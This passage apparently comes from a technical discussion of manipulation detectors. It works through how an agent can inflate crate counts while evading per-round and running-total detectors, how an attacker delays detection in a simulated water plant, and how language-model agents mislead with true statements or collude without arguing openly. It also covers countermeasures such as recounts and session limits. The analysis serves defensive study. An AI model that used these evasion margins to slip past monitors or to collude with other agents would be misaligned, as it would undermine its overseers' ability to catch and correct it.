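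In the crate example, the detector that judges each round separately lets E add 160 crates in 20 rounds. If a second test requires equal numbers of positive and negative residuals, E can push in only ten rounds and adds about 80. The same test would hardly improve the detector that keeps a running total. A round with a residual near zero lowers the total by 2, so E can push by 4 in the next round and still add 2 per round on average. An operator should therefore calculate or test how a second signal changes the worst case, especially since each additional test can also cause more false alarms.

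### What avoiding the detector costs

The best argument for an imperfect detector is that a manipulator may have to give up speed or influence to avoid it. The water plant provides direct evidence. A pH below 5 would damage the plant's filters. When the detector predicted pH with the most detailed of three models, an undetected attacker would have needed more than five minutes to reach that level, compared with less than three minutes with either of the other models. In the simulated money game of Alon and colleagues, the deceptive sender gave up earnings to pass the receiver's checks.

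Both results come from systems in which the detector can predict honest behaviour precisely, either from physical laws or from exact probabilities. The evidence is much weaker for groups of language models, and in some experiments the manipulators could have avoided a detector without giving up much. Hu and colleagues' misleading feeds contained only true statements, so a detector that looks for false ones would have missed them. In more than half of the collusion attempts that Mohsin and Rahman studied, no colluder argued for the target option before the vote, so checking for public advocacy would have found nothing.

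Slowing a manipulator also reduces the harm only if something stops it in time. In the crate example, E needs 20 rounds to build up an error of 46 crates. If the operator counts the crates independently after every fifth round and corrects the record, the error never exceeds 16. A fixed limit of five rounds per session would have the same effect. Without a limit or a recount, the detector only delays the harm. Urbina and colleagues found that, given enough time, none of their three models could stop an undetected attacker from pushing the pH below 5.
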